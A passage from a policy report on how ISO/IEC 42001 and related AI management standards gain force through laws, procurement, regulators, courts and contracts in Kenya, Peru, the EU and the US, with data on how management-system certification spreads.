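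The Council does not seem to have declared the AI code a Kenya Standard. The Kenya Gazette's *Declaration of Kenya Standards* (2025), a notice from that October, covers ginger paste, prayer mats and bamboo drinking straws but not the code. The Council could have declared it in another notice. But CMS, in a guide that mentions events of March 2025, describes the code as not yet finalised or gazetted, and Digital Policy Alert's timeline ends with the close of the consultation. The code is probably still a draft, more than two and a half years after its release.

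EY (2025), summarising Kenya's AI strategy, nevertheless lists the draft among the instruments the country relies on in the absence of an AI law. Given KEBS's own warning, the draft is a weak instrument to rely on.

Kenya's data protection regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, has since issued a *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) that explains how the Data Protection Act applies to AI. It classes credit scoring as a high-risk use and warns that biased training data can disadvantage people because of their gender. The Office lists the Constitution, the Act and "international best practices" among the instruments it considered, but does not name the KEBS code. The lender has more reason to study this guidance than the draft code, because the Office can investigate the lender and impose sanctions.

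The information ministry has taken a third route by putting a draft AI policy out for comment until 4 August 2026. In *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape*, Issaias and Khaoma (2026) expect it to lead to changes in existing laws. The policy may eventually settle what role, if any, the code should have.

Kenya found it easier to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 than to write its own code, which helps explain why adoption is so popular. KEBS was citing the standard under a Kenyan number within about four months of its publication. KEBS's own code needed a drafting committee, a consultation and a workshop that a foreign government paid for, and the code still has no official status.

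### Who wrote the text

Most of the countries that adopt ISO/IEC 42001 had little part in writing it. National standards bodies nominate the experts who do the drafting, and they can join SC 42 as participating members, which are expected to vote on drafts, or as observers, which can comment. Standards Australia says experts from over 50 countries helped develop the standard. This is a broad group for a technical document, but ISO has about 170 members, so most presumably sent nobody.

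Taking part requires money and staff time. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), published eight months before the standard, lists some of the obstacles: standards organisations charge substantial membership fees, they rarely make current drafts public, and most people with the right expertise already work in industry. These obstacles are presumably greater for a standards body with a small budget and few AI specialists than for a British charity like the Institute. The Institute cites a precedent from food safety, where richer countries led the work on international standards and exporters in poorer countries found the added costs harder to bear.

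In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argued more broadly that ISO and IEC are private rule-makers whose apparently technical decisions produce winners and losers. A firm whose existing practice becomes the international standard avoids the cost of switching, which its competitors have to pay. Influence goes to those who get involved early and whose national standards system can present a common position. Büthe and Mattli found that European firms tended to do better than American ones because the American system was more fragmented. Kenya's committee is unlikely to do well if even American companies could lose out in this way.

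Their evidence on ISO and IEC concerns product standards, however, where the choice of a particular valve or plug can make a competitor's design obsolete. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves so many choices to each organisation that it probably gives no company's technology a comparable advantage. Any bias is more likely to come from what it omits. A standard that lets lenders set their own limits suits lenders better than applicants. The limits may be left open because the text has to suit every industry, but loan applicants in Nairobi had little chance to argue for anything stricter.

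ISO defends its standards as the product of consensus among national bodies. Each participating member has one vote, so a small country's vote counts for as much as China's. ISO defines consensus as general agreement in which no important interest maintains its opposition on a substantial issue, even if support is not unanimous. A draft also needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and fails if more than a quarter of all votes are negative. National bodies are meant to consult consumers and public authorities as well as industry, and ISO runs training and support programmes for developing countries.

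These rules make it hard for one government or company to dictate a standard. They do less for people who never hear about the draft, because ISO can reach consensus without them. Equal votes also matter less if only some countries can afford to send experts to the drafting meetings.

Some African institutions are trying to build their own expertise. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that Eswatini's new centre aims to help African businesses adopt AI responsibly and to reduce dependence on external assessments. A centre like this could also train people to take part in SC 42, though it came too late to influence the current text of ISO/IEC 42001.

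### Paying to read the standard

Kenya's Data Protection Act is free to read, but ISO/IEC 42001 has sold for around 200 Swiss francs in ISO's shop. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that standards tend to refer to other standards, which also cost money. The Kenya Bureau of Standards claims copyright in Kenya Standards and forbids reproducing them without permission. A rejected loan applicant would therefore probably have to pay to find out what the lender's certificate means.

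Access is better in some places. Inacal directs readers to the Peruvian text in its online reading room. Kenya's draft code is free to read on the WTO's website and is the easiest Kenyan AI text for the public to consult, although KEBS told people not to use it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on access to harmonised standards in March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org* (case C-588/21 P). Harmonised standards are European standards written at the European Commission's request to support EU law. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four of them, on the safety of toys and the release of nickel. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards bodies, and a lower court agreed. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there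 was an overriding public interest in disclosing them because people need to be able to find out what the law requires of a product.

The judgment did not abolish copyright in standards, and it does not extend to ordinary voluntary standards. It does not make ISO/IEC 42001 free even in Europe, because the EU has commissioned a separate standard to support the AI Act.

Standards bodies argue that they need the income from sales, which helps pay for committees and secretariats. Without it, they would depend more on governments or corporate sponsors. The argument is reasonable, particularly for anyone who already worries about industry's influence, but it is strongest for documents that only engineers and auditors need to read. If Kenya relied on ISO/IEC 42001 in place of a statute, loan applicants would need to read the standard for the same reason they need access to the law, and the European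 judgment would not help them.

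## How a voluntary standard becomes binding

KS ISO/IEC 42001 stays voluntary until a law, tender, licence, statutory defence, lawsuit or contract gives it force. These differ in whom they bind, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach, and how much law a country must already have for them to work.

### Reference in a law or decree

The most direct way to make a voluntary standard binding is to pass a law that requires people to follow it. The legislature or ministry writes a short duty and leaves the detail to the standard. The law determines who must comply, which authority checks compliance and what the penalty is, so a legal reference to a standard can be anything from an enforceable obligation to a suggestion.

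A law can make the standard compulsory or accept it as one way of meeting a broader duty. It can also name a particular edition or refer to whichever edition is current. Officials know what they are imposing if the law names an edition, but that text may go out of date. Referring to the current edition avoids this problem, but it lets an international committee change a country's legal duties without a vote in that country.

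### Peru's AI decree

Peru has made ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory for part of its public sector. Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, published in the official gazette El Peruano as *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025), implements a 2023 law on promoting AI. It came out on 9 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, with most duties phased in later.

Article 28.2 requires public bodies to use NTP-ISO/IEC 42001:2025, the Peruvian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, for developing AI systems. It does not require a certificate, so a ministry can judge its own conformity. It also covers only development. Elsewhere the decree distinguishes developers, who design, program or train a system, from implementers, who integrate or deploy one. A ministry that buys a finished system could therefore argue that Article 28.2 does not apply to it.

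Private firms have no such duty. Under Article 33, the government only promotes the standard to them, along with several others on information security and AI. Article 31 requires private developers and implementers to have clear policies on matters such as privacy and accountability, "taking international technical standards as a reference", which is a fairly weak instruction.

But the decree settles some questions that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open. It bans certain uses of AI, such as predicting from someone's personality that they will commit a crime, and classes others, including credit assessment, as high-risk. If the Nairobi lender moved to Lima, it could no longer decide for itself whether its credit-scoring model was high-risk. It would have to keep a register of the model's data sources and logic, tell applicants in advance what the model does, and have trained staff who can overrule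 it.

Under Peruvian law, a private lender would not have to assess its model's impact. Article 30 requires public bodies with high-risk systems to carry out an impact assessment, but Article 32 makes it voluntary for private firms. Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment, so on this point the lender would have to do more to get a certificate covering the model than to comply with the law. Public bodies must also audit their systems for security weaknesses and bias before launch and throughout their use, which is a more specific duty than any in the standard.

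The supervisor is the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, part of the prime minister's office. It can request information and send recommendations or technical alerts, but the decree gives it no power to fine anyone. Under Article 34, it reports public officials to the Comptroller General, the state auditor, when their organisations fail to implement the decree. It refers suspected violations of data protection, intellectual property or other rights and laws to the responsible authorities. People who think an AI system has harmed them can complain to the data protection authority, the consumer protection agency or the cybercrime police.

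A ministry that ignores the standard therefore risks an investigation of its officials. A private lender that keeps no register faces less risk, unless another authority can already punish it. Article 2 of the decree requires the organisations involved to pay for everything from their existing budgets.

The deadlines depend on the type of organisation and, for private firms, on how they use AI:

| Deadline | Public bodies | Private uses of AI |
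|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Ministries and other executive bodies, Congress, the courts, autonomous constitutional bodies | Health, education, justice, security, economy and finance |
| September 2027 | Regional governments, public universities, the social health insurer, state-owned companies | Transport, commerce, labour |
| September 2028 | Municipalities of types A, B and C | Production, agriculture, energy, mining |
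| September 2029 | None | All other uses |

Small firms have two years and microenterprises three. For municipalities of types D to G, the duties on public bodies are optional "according to their resources and capacities". These are generally the smaller municipalities and probably make up most of Peru's total.

The first deadline passed three months ago. There seems to be no public count of the ministries and courts that met it, and no report that the Secretariat has referred an official to the Comptroller General for missing it. The Secretariat must report on AI progress to a congressional committee by the end of each March, so the first official account may come in 2027. So far, Peru is evidence that a government can make the standard compulsory in one sentence, but not that public bodies follow it.

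### Peru's earlier security mandates

Peru has made voluntary standards binding before, in information security. In 2007, a ministerial resolution made a Peruvian edition of ISO/IEC 17799, a code of good security practice, compulsory for public bodies. A 2016 resolution did the same for ISO/IEC 27001.

These mandates should be the best available test of Article 28.2, since they applied the same method to similar standards in the same public sector. However, there appear to be no published figures on how many public bodies complied with either one. Even a low figure would have given the Secretariat a baseline to improve on. After almost two decades of compulsory security standards, it is still unclear whether making a standard compulsory changes much in Peruvian ministries.

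The 2007 resolution shows the risk of naming a particular edition in law. ISO and IEC renumbered the code as ISO/IEC 27002 that year and replaced its text in 2013 and again in 2022, but the resolution remained in force until the AI decree repealed it. The decree requires public bodies to use the current editions of ISO/IEC 27002 and of ISO 31000, a standard on risk management. For AI management, however, Article 28.2 names the 2025 edition, so it will need amending when ISO and IEC revise the standard.

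### Public procurement

A government that cannot pass an AI law can still apply a standard through its purchasing. A ministry can require bidders to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, give certified bidders extra points, or make compliance with the standard a term of the contract. The British government has similarly required suppliers for certain contracts to hold a computer security certificate under its Cyber Essentials scheme since 2014.

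When a government requires its suppliers to be certified to a standard, the requirement binds only firms that want the contract. Purchasing officials check compliance, and may only look at a certificate before they award the contract. A bidder without a certificate loses the sale. A supplier that lets its certificate lapse can lose the contract or owe damages, and in serious cases the government may exclude it from future tenders.

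The wording of the tender matters because a certificate may not cover the product on sale, as happened with the lender's chatbot. A careful ministry would require a certificate that covers the system it is buying. The standard has no performance requirements, so the ministry could add its own by asking for test results and setting limits, such as a maximum difference in error rates between men and women.

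Procurement could matter a good deal for AI in public hospitals, schools and welfare offices, but it would hardly affect a private lender that sells nothing to the government. One drawback is that a small local company may be unable to afford a certificate that a foreign competitor already has. Tenders that accept equivalent evidence reduce this problem, though officials then have to judge what counts as equivalent.

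### Conditions set by existing regulators

A country without an AI regulator usually has a central bank, a telecoms authority and a medicines agency. These regulators can require the firms they license to follow an AI management standard, if their statutes allow it. India's securities regulator did this with an information security standard in 2024, when it made ISO/IEC 27001 certification compulsory for stock exchanges and certain other large institutions.

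Of the methods that need no new statute, making a standard a licence condition comes closest to ordinary regulation. In Kenya, for example, digital lenders have needed a licence from the central bank since 2022. The central bank does not appear to have made ISO/IEC 42001 a condition of that licence. If it has the power to do so and used it, the condition would bind every licensed lender, including those that would never have sought a certificate. Central bank supervisors could demand records without a lender's consent, and a lender that refused would risk its licence.

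A regulator can also add requirements that the standard omits. The central bank could require lenders to include credit scoring in the scope of their AI management systems, report approval rates by sex every quarter and explain any gap above five percentage points. The lender could then no longer set its own limit at 15 points and ignore every gap below it.

A regulator can make certification a licence condition only in the sector it oversees. The Central Bank of Kenya, for example, cannot regulate AI that screens job applicants for a hotel or marks school exams. Its staff would also need to understand what they were checking, and a regulator with too few specialists might accept the certificate without reviewing the system itself. Certification would then be compulsory, but the quality of the check would still depend on the certification body.

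### Legal defences for firms that follow a framework

Some laws reward firms for following a standard without requiring them to. For example, under India's 2011 rules on personal data, a company counted as having reasonable security practices if it implemented IS/ISO/IEC 27001, the Indian edition of the security standard, and had an approved independent auditor check it regularly. This protected the company against claims for compensation after a data leak. A newer data protection law is replacing these rules.

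American states have applied the idea to AI. The United States has no federal AI regulator, so state attorneys general enforce the states' AI laws. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, including developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and must first give the firm 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, depending partly on whether the firm could have fixed it.

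The Act gives a firm a defence if it discovers its own violation. One way to qualify is to find the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's risk management framework for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 probably counts as one, though the Act does not name it. A certificate alone would not be enough, because the firm must also have found the violation.

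The Texas defence would matter little to the lender, which faces hardly any risk from the Act. Under the Act, a difference in outcomes between groups is not enough on its own to prove intent to discriminate, so a 12-point gap between men and women would probably not violate this law, with or without a management system.

Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, required firms to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including those about loans. Firms that deployed such systems had to run a risk management programme, and the Act named ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework as benchmarks for it. A firm that found and corrected a violation could also defend itself by showing that it otherwise complied with one of those frameworks.

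The 2024 version of Colorado's Act shows how such a law can work, but it is a less reliable guide to the state's current rules. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and postponed the Act's start to June 2026. They then appear to have replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions before it took effect, so a firm should not count on the 2024 defence. A legislature can easily withdraw this kind of reward, and with it one of the reasons to follow the standard.

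A legal defence for firms that follow a standard does not oblige any firm to follow it. A firm decides whether to seek the defence, the attorney general or a court checks the claim once there is a case, and a firm that fails to qualify faces the ordinary penalty. A defence is therefore useful only where a law imposes a penalty. Kenya could promise certified lenders immunity from fines for unfair AI, but the promise would mean little while no such fines exist.

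### Evidence of reasonable care in court

A standard can also be used in a lawsuit even if no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, the claimant normally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and so caused a loss. A published standard helps a court decide what a reasonable firm would have done.

A voluntary standard can affect firms that never adopted it. A claimant could argue that a reasonable lender assesses the impact of its credit-scoring model, as KS ISO/IEC 42001 requires, and that the defendant did not. The judge would decide how much weight to give the argument, probably after hearing from experts, and could award damages. The argument should get stronger as more lenders adopt the standard, because the standard would then describe normal practice.

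A firm that did follow the standard could use that as a defence, but courts do not have to accept common practice as good enough. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932, tugs lost two coal barges in a storm after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court held that a whole industry's practice can fall short of reasonable care. The ruling does not bind Kenyan judges, but they could reason the same way about an industry that tolerates large gaps between men and women.

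The lender looks careful for having considered the 12-point gap in its risk assessment. But the manager's signature shows that the lender knowingly kept the gap, which may look worse than ignorance. A lawyer might therefore advise the lender to write less down, although the standard depends on thorough records.

Lawsuits are of little practical use to most rejected loan applicants. The loan may be worth less than the cost of a lawyer, and the applicant may not know that software made the decision. She would also have to persuade the court that the lender owed her a duty of care and that a fairer model would have approved her. Lawsuits are more promising where AI causes a large and visible injury, for example in a hospital.

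### Private contracts and insurance

Two firms can make the standard binding between themselves by contract. A foreign bank that funds the Nairobi lender could require a certificate as a condition of funding, and large customers can pass similar demands down their supply chains. The contract can also give the bank the right to inspect records. If the lender breaks its promise, the bank can withdraw funding or claim damages.

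The bank can choose whether to enforce the contract, and it has little reason to do so if unfair loans are profitable. Applicants are not parties to the contract and usually cannot enforce it. It protects them only as far as their interests match the bank's, for example when the bank worries about its reputation.

An insurer can similarly ask about AI management before it sells a policy, charge certified firms less, or make the standard a condition of cover. If a firm gives a false answer, the insurer may refuse to pay. This could work well where insurers have enough past claims to tell good risks from bad ones, but they have few for AI, and they can also choose not to cover it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude claims over generative AI from general liability policies.

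Insurers also base premiums only on the losses they expect to pay for. If women in Nairobi cannot realistically sue over the 12-point gap, the lender's premium need not reflect it.

### Why the EU commissioned a different standard

The EU has a binding AI law and public authorities to enforce it, so it needed a standard only as practical guidance on how to comply. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, roughly the companies that develop them and put them on the market, to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate for guidance on this requirement.

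The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard for the quality management system in the EU AI Act. Its *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that international texts are preferred in European standardisation, but that the "goals and definitions" of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the Act's system. The Commission therefore asked CEN and CENELEC to write a new standard, EN 18286. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

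Citation in the Official Journal makes EN 18286 a harmonised standard with a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows it does not have to prove separately that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Authorities must presume that it does, and must prove otherwise if they disagree. Because the Commission's account allows authorities to disprove conformity, an explanatory text from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, is a little too strong in describing manufacturers that rely on such standards as "automatically deemed compliant".

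EN 18286 is still voluntary. A provider can use ISO/IEC 42001 or its own method instead, but must then show how this satisfies the Act. Adam Leon Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, calls this a heavier burden of proof in return for flexibility. Even following EN ISO/IEC 42001, the European edition, gives companies no presumption of conformity.

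The October 2025 draft of the new standard, CEN's *prEN 18286*, shows how its approach differs, although the final text may have changed in places:

| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | Draft of EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Manage AI in line with the organisation's own policy and objectives | Comply with the AI Act, which is how the draft defines "quality" |
| Risk | Risks to the organisation's AI objectives, which it judges by its own criteria | Harm to people's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment |
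| Scope | The organisation decides which of its AI to include | The provider lists the AI systems covered, taking the legal requirements into account |
| After release | The organisation decides what to monitor | The provider needs a strategy for the monitoring that the Act requires |
| Serious incidents | Controls on communicating incidents, which the organisation can exclude with reasons | The provider needs a strategy for meeting the Act's rules on serious incidents |

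If the lender had built its credit-scoring model itself and operated in Portugal, it could still get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its chatbot alone. But once Article 17 applied to the credit-scoring model, the lender would break the law if it had no quality management system for that model. The 12-point gap could also count as a serious incident if it breached a legal duty that protects fundamental rights, such as a ban on sex discrimination, although it would not necessarily be a nonconformity under ISO/IEC 42001.

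The draft EN 18286 also defines "requirement" more narrowly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. ISO/IEC 42001 includes expectations that are "generally implied", which gives an assertive auditor some room to argue for equal treatment. EN 18286 omits those words and counts only requirements that are stated and obligatory. This is workable because the AI Act states so many requirements.

EN 18286 is still a management standard, so following it does not prove that a model is accurate or fair. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents it as the first of a series. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. A provider that follows only EN 18286 gets no presumption of conformity in the other areas.

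Public authorities still enforce the rules. For most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, providers assess their own conformity before selling a system, but national authorities can demand their documents and order them to correct or withdraw it. Providers that breach their obligations face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These powers will matter only if member states staff the authorities properly, which many have been slow to do.

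The EU has also found that a law can become dependent on its standards. In 2024 the JRC, the Commission's research service, expected the high-risk rules to start within two or three years (*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*). The private committees writing the standards took longer than planned, and this delayed the law. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, and the preamble to the amending law, on EUR-Lex, mentions the late standards. European Parliament Research now gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect (*AI Act*, 2025, updated 2026).

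The EU has not solved the problem of public participation either. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how the standards bodies write AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Europeans have an official who can raise the matter with the Commission, but Kenyans had no comparable way to question SC 42 about ISO/IEC 42001.

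### How EU law reaches exporters

The AI Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It can also apply when a company outside the EU runs the system but people in the EU use its output. If a Nairobi software company sells a credit-scoring model to a bank in Lisbon, the company will need a quality management system under Article 17 and a representative in the EU. CEN's draft expressly includes providers outside the EU that sell there or plan to.

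An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would give the company a head start, because many of the procedures overlap and the draft has an annex matching the two standards' clauses. The company would still have to add whatever the Act requires beyond those procedures. Otherwise, European authorities could keep its model off their market, which may be a stronger threat than any it faces at home.

Kenyans might benefit indirectly if the company finds it cheaper to sell one well-tested model everywhere than to maintain a worse one for Kenya. But the AI Act does not require this, and a model adjusted to treat Portuguese applicants fairly may still treat Kenyan ones unfairly, because their credit histories and incomes differ. The Act does not cover the Nairobi lender, which built its own model and lends only to Kenyans.

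KEBS could in principle publish a Kenyan version of EN 18286, as it has apparently done with ISO/IEC 42001, but it would be of limited use because the draft defines quality as compliance with the EU's AI Act. Kenya would first need to replace every reference to European law with a Kenyan rule, and most of those rules do not exist yet.

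## Why firms get certified and where certification spreads

Neither Kenyan nor European law obliges the Nairobi lender to follow ISO/IEC 42001. It will get certified only if it sees an advantage or if a company it depends on asks it to. Firms have faced the same choice over older management standards since the 1990s, and most of the evidence suggests that customers, particularly foreign ones, are a main reason they get certified.

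### What the certificate counts show

The best figures come from the ISO Survey, a year-end count of valid certificates reported by accredited certification bodies. IAF CertSearch's online archive, *ISO Survey*, holds the results from 1993 onwards. The table gives worldwide totals in thousands for the three older standards.

| End of year | ISO 9001 (quality) | ISO 14001 (environment) | ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) |
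|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 897 | 129 | 6 |
| 2018 | 879 | 307 | 32 |
| 2020 | 917 | 348 | 44 |
| 2022 | 1,265 | 530 | 72 |
| 2023 | 838 | 300 | 47 |
| 2024 | 1,474 | 676 | 97 |

At the end of 2025 there were 1.61 million ISO 9001 certificates and 739,000 ISO 14001 certificates, according to the *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) by Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies.

The 2023 collapse in the worldwide count of ISO 9001 certificates was caused by a gap in reporting. According to Kline's *ISO 9001 Certification Number*, China supplied no figures that year. China has more certificates than any other country, and Statista's *Countries with the highest number of valid ISO 9001 certificates worldwide* (2024) puts its 2022 total at about 552,000. The worldwide count fell by only 427,000, so the number outside China must have gone up.

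China returned to the survey in 2024 with 651,851 ISO 9001 certificates, according to Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024*, a summary by a certification body. That is slightly more than the worldwide increase of 636,140. If the 2023 total left China out completely, certificates in the rest of the world fell by about 2%, while the published total rose by 76%. By contrast, ISO/IEC 27001 certificates rose by about a third from 2023 to 2024 outside the leading country, evidently China, which had 33,359 in 2024.

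The survey has smaller breaks too. ISO warns in its note on the 2020 results that participation by certification bodies is voluntary and varies from year to year, which particularly affects the figures for individual countries. It does not publish a list of participants because many certification bodies treat their client data as a trade secret, according to the consultancy Mesopartner. Some certification bodies have also confused certificates with sites. A bank with 40 branches might have one certificate covering 40 sites, and a certification body that reports this as 40 certificates inflates the total. Small changes in this series therefore mean very little.

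ISO 9001 had already spread widely by 2006, and China accounts for most of its growth since then. In 2024, China held 44% of the world's ISO 9001 certificates, more than Italy (about 101,000), India (95,000) or the United States (fewer than 29,000). It also held 56% of ISO 14001 certificates. ISO/IEC 27001 has far fewer certificates than either standard but has grown faster, from about 6,000 in 2006 to 97,000 in 2024.

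These numbers do not rise or fall with the strength of a country's law. Italy and Germany have many regulators and many certificates, while the United States has far fewer certificates than expected for the size of its economy.

### Buyers, governments and imitation

Researchers have mostly explained the spread of certification by looking at who pressures firms to get it. In *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices*, Isin Guler, Mauro Guillén and John Muir Macpherson (2002) tracked certificates in the ISO 9000 series, which includes ISO 9001, across 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. They asked whether a country gained certificates faster when its firms had more exposure to governments, foreign multinationals or trading partners that favoured the standard.

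All of these mattered. Governments and multinationals could push firms into certification because firms depended on them for contracts and investment. Certification also spread between close trading partners, through both demands and shared knowledge. The study also found imitation between countries with similar positions in world trade, even if they traded little with each other. For example, if Kenya and Ghana both sell outsourced office work to British companies, a Kenyan firm has a reason to get a certificate that its Ghanaian rivals already hold.

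Country totals cannot show what happened inside firms. In *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, Charles Corbett (2006) used a survey of more than 5,000 respondents in nine countries to test a popular account of how the standard spread. According to this account, European firms adopted it first and asked their suppliers, including those abroad, to do the same, and it then spread within the suppliers' countries to local firms that did not export to Europe themselves.

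Corbett's results were consistent with this account. The last step is the most relevant to Nairobi because it suggests that certification can spread to firms with no foreign customers. A Kenyan software company might get certified to keep a bank in Lisbon as a client, then ask its own data supplier for a certificate, and a local competitor might copy them both. But the survey relied on what firms reported about themselves, and the results could have other explanations, such as consultants selling the standard to everyone at once.

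Large buyers such as General Motors, Ford and BMW have applied this pressure by requiring overseas suppliers to hold ISO 14001 certificates. Some certified firms then make demands of their own suppliers. A study of Japanese facilities found that those with ISO 14001 were 40% more likely than others to assess their suppliers' environmental performance.

Governments encourage certification as buyers and also promote it as industrial policy. China's market regulator presents accreditation as a way to upgrade domestic industry and help Chinese products abroad, according to Legal Daily's *193万份有效认证证书全球领跑* (2026). By August 2026, 1.93 million valid certificates of all types carried the Chinese accreditation service's mark. Few governments without an AI regulator could organise certification on that scale.

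What drives certification also changes as a standard gets older. *An Institutional Perspective on the Diffusion of International Management System Standards* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho) compared the spread of ISO 14001 across 139 countries in 1996–2000 and 2001–2006. In the early period, certification was more common where the government was strongly committed to environmental protection and civil society was active. It was less common in countries with many law firms per head, perhaps because firms feared that their own records of environmental problems would end up in court, a worry shared by the manager who signed off the lender's 12-point gap.

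These factors faded after 2000. Trade links and the presence of ISO 9000 certificates mattered both before and after 2000, and firms increasingly followed neighbouring countries. By 2006, 140 countries had at least one ISO 14001 certificate, but ten countries had about 72% of all certificates.

The ISO 14001 record gives no reason to expect ISO/IEC 42001 certificates to appear first in countries that lack AI rules, where they would have to fill the gap left by the state. Government commitment helped ISO 14001 most in its early years, and the AI standard, at three years old, is probably still in that phase. Kenya's trade links and its firms with ISO 9001 certificates should help certification spread there.

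Firms can also value a standard for its own sake. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* describes a survey of 861 standards users, mostly European organisations and smaller businesses. Respondents gave quality and safety as their main reasons for adopting standards, though regulatory compliance and suppliers' requirements also mattered. But the survey asked about using standards, which firms can do without paying for certification. Outside pressure presumably matters more for certification, because a certificate is meant to convince outsiders.

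### Certification where the state is weak

*Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*, by Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash (2013), is the study closest to the question of standards without a regulator. It starts from a problem that exporters face in countries with a reputation for poor enforcement. A foreign buyer cannot see how a particular factory treats its waste, so the buyer judges it by its country. A clean factory in a country where firms are known to bribe inspectors therefore looks as bad as a dirty one. The clean factory can use an ISO 14001 certificate to set itself apart.

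If this is right, foreign buyers would increase certification mainly in badly governed countries. A factory in a country with strict, honest inspectors needs a certificate less, since buyers already assume it obeys the law.

Berliner and Prakash tested this on 129 countries from 1997 to 2009. They first measured how much pressure each country's export markets put on its firms:

Export pressure on country i = Σ C_j × (X_ij / X_i)

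Here C_j is the number of ISO 14001 certificates in country j, X_ij is the value of country i's exports to country j, and X_i is the value of all country i's exports. The sum covers every country that country i exports to. A country that sends 80% of its exports to a market with 20,000 certificates and 20% to a market with 100 would score 16,020. With the shares reversed, it would score 4,080. Berliner and Prakash built a similar measure for foreign investment, using the number of certificates in the investors' home countries.

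The study used the World Bank's corruption indicator to stand in for the quality of environmental enforcement. Its model estimated whether export and investment pressure affected certificate numbers differently in more corrupt countries. The controls included national income, trade openness, ISO 9000 certificates and fixed differences between countries. The explanatory variables came from the previous year, which reduces the risk of mistaking an effect of certification for its cause.

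Both kinds of pressure had a stronger effect on certification where corruption was worse. Where corruption was low, they had no significant effect or were associated with fewer certificates.

Political scientists have long disagreed about what makes firms join voluntary schemes. Some argue that firms join only in the "shadow of hierarchy", meaning when they expect the government to step in if they don't. Others think outside forces, such as foreign customers, can replace the government's threat. Berliner and Prakash's results support the second view, at least for joining, because firms in weak states did sign up and the pressure came from abroad.

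The study has some limits as evidence about AI. It counts certificates by country, so it cannot show that the certified firms were the exporters. Corruption also differs from the absence of a law. Most of these countries had environmental laws that officials failed to enforce, and ISO 14001 requires a commitment to comply with them. A certified factory could therefore tell buyers that it obeyed rules its neighbours ignored, but a Kenyan AI company has fewer such rules to obey.

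The result also depends on a country's export markets, because export pressure in the formula is high only if the country sells to places where ISO 14001 is common. A badly governed country whose customers do not care about the certificate gets a low score, however much its own people need protection.

Ivan Montiel, Bryan Husted and Petra Christmann studied ISO 14001 certification in Mexico in *Using Private Management Standard Certification to Reduce Information Asymmetries in Corrupt Environments* (2012). They distinguished corruption in the field a standard covers from corruption in general. Firms were more likely to get certified where environmental enforcement was corrupt, much as Berliner and Prakash would predict, but less likely where general corruption was high. If people suspect that anything can be bought, they will suspect that certificates can be bought too, which leaves firms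 little reason to pay for one.

Certificates can therefore be worth little to exporters, either because their country is already well governed or because it is so corrupt that nobody trusts its certificates. The best conditions for a private standard seem to be a weak regulator and a reasonably honest private sector. Some countries without an AI regulator meet these conditions, but not all do.

### How many AI certificates exist

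The ISO Survey first covered ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition, two years after the standard was published, but no certification totals, worldwide or by country or sector, seem to have circulated outside the survey's own tables.

Global ACI's survey totals give a rough upper limit on the number of AI certificates. It reports just over 3.28 million certificates at the end of 2025 for all the standards in the survey. The three largest, for quality, the environment and workplace safety, account for 2.95 million, which leaves about 330,000 for the rest. The smaller standards already had about 271,000 in 2024, and the 2025 edition added ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, and a standard on legal compliance. Unless the older ones shrank, the AI standard cannot have had more than about 70,000 certificates. The real number is probably far lower, because ordinary growth in information security and the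 other standards would account for much of the difference.

The survey leaves out certificates from unaccredited certification bodies. On 17 November 2025, six weeks before the survey's cut-off date, BSI, the British standards and certification body, announced that it was the first in the world to gain accreditation from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service for ISO/IEC 42001 (BSI (2025) also mentions an accreditation from the Dutch service). Early counts for this new standard will therefore partly reflect how quickly accreditation bodies began to cover it. The count could rise in 2026 because more certification bodies gain accreditation, even if firms change little about what they do.

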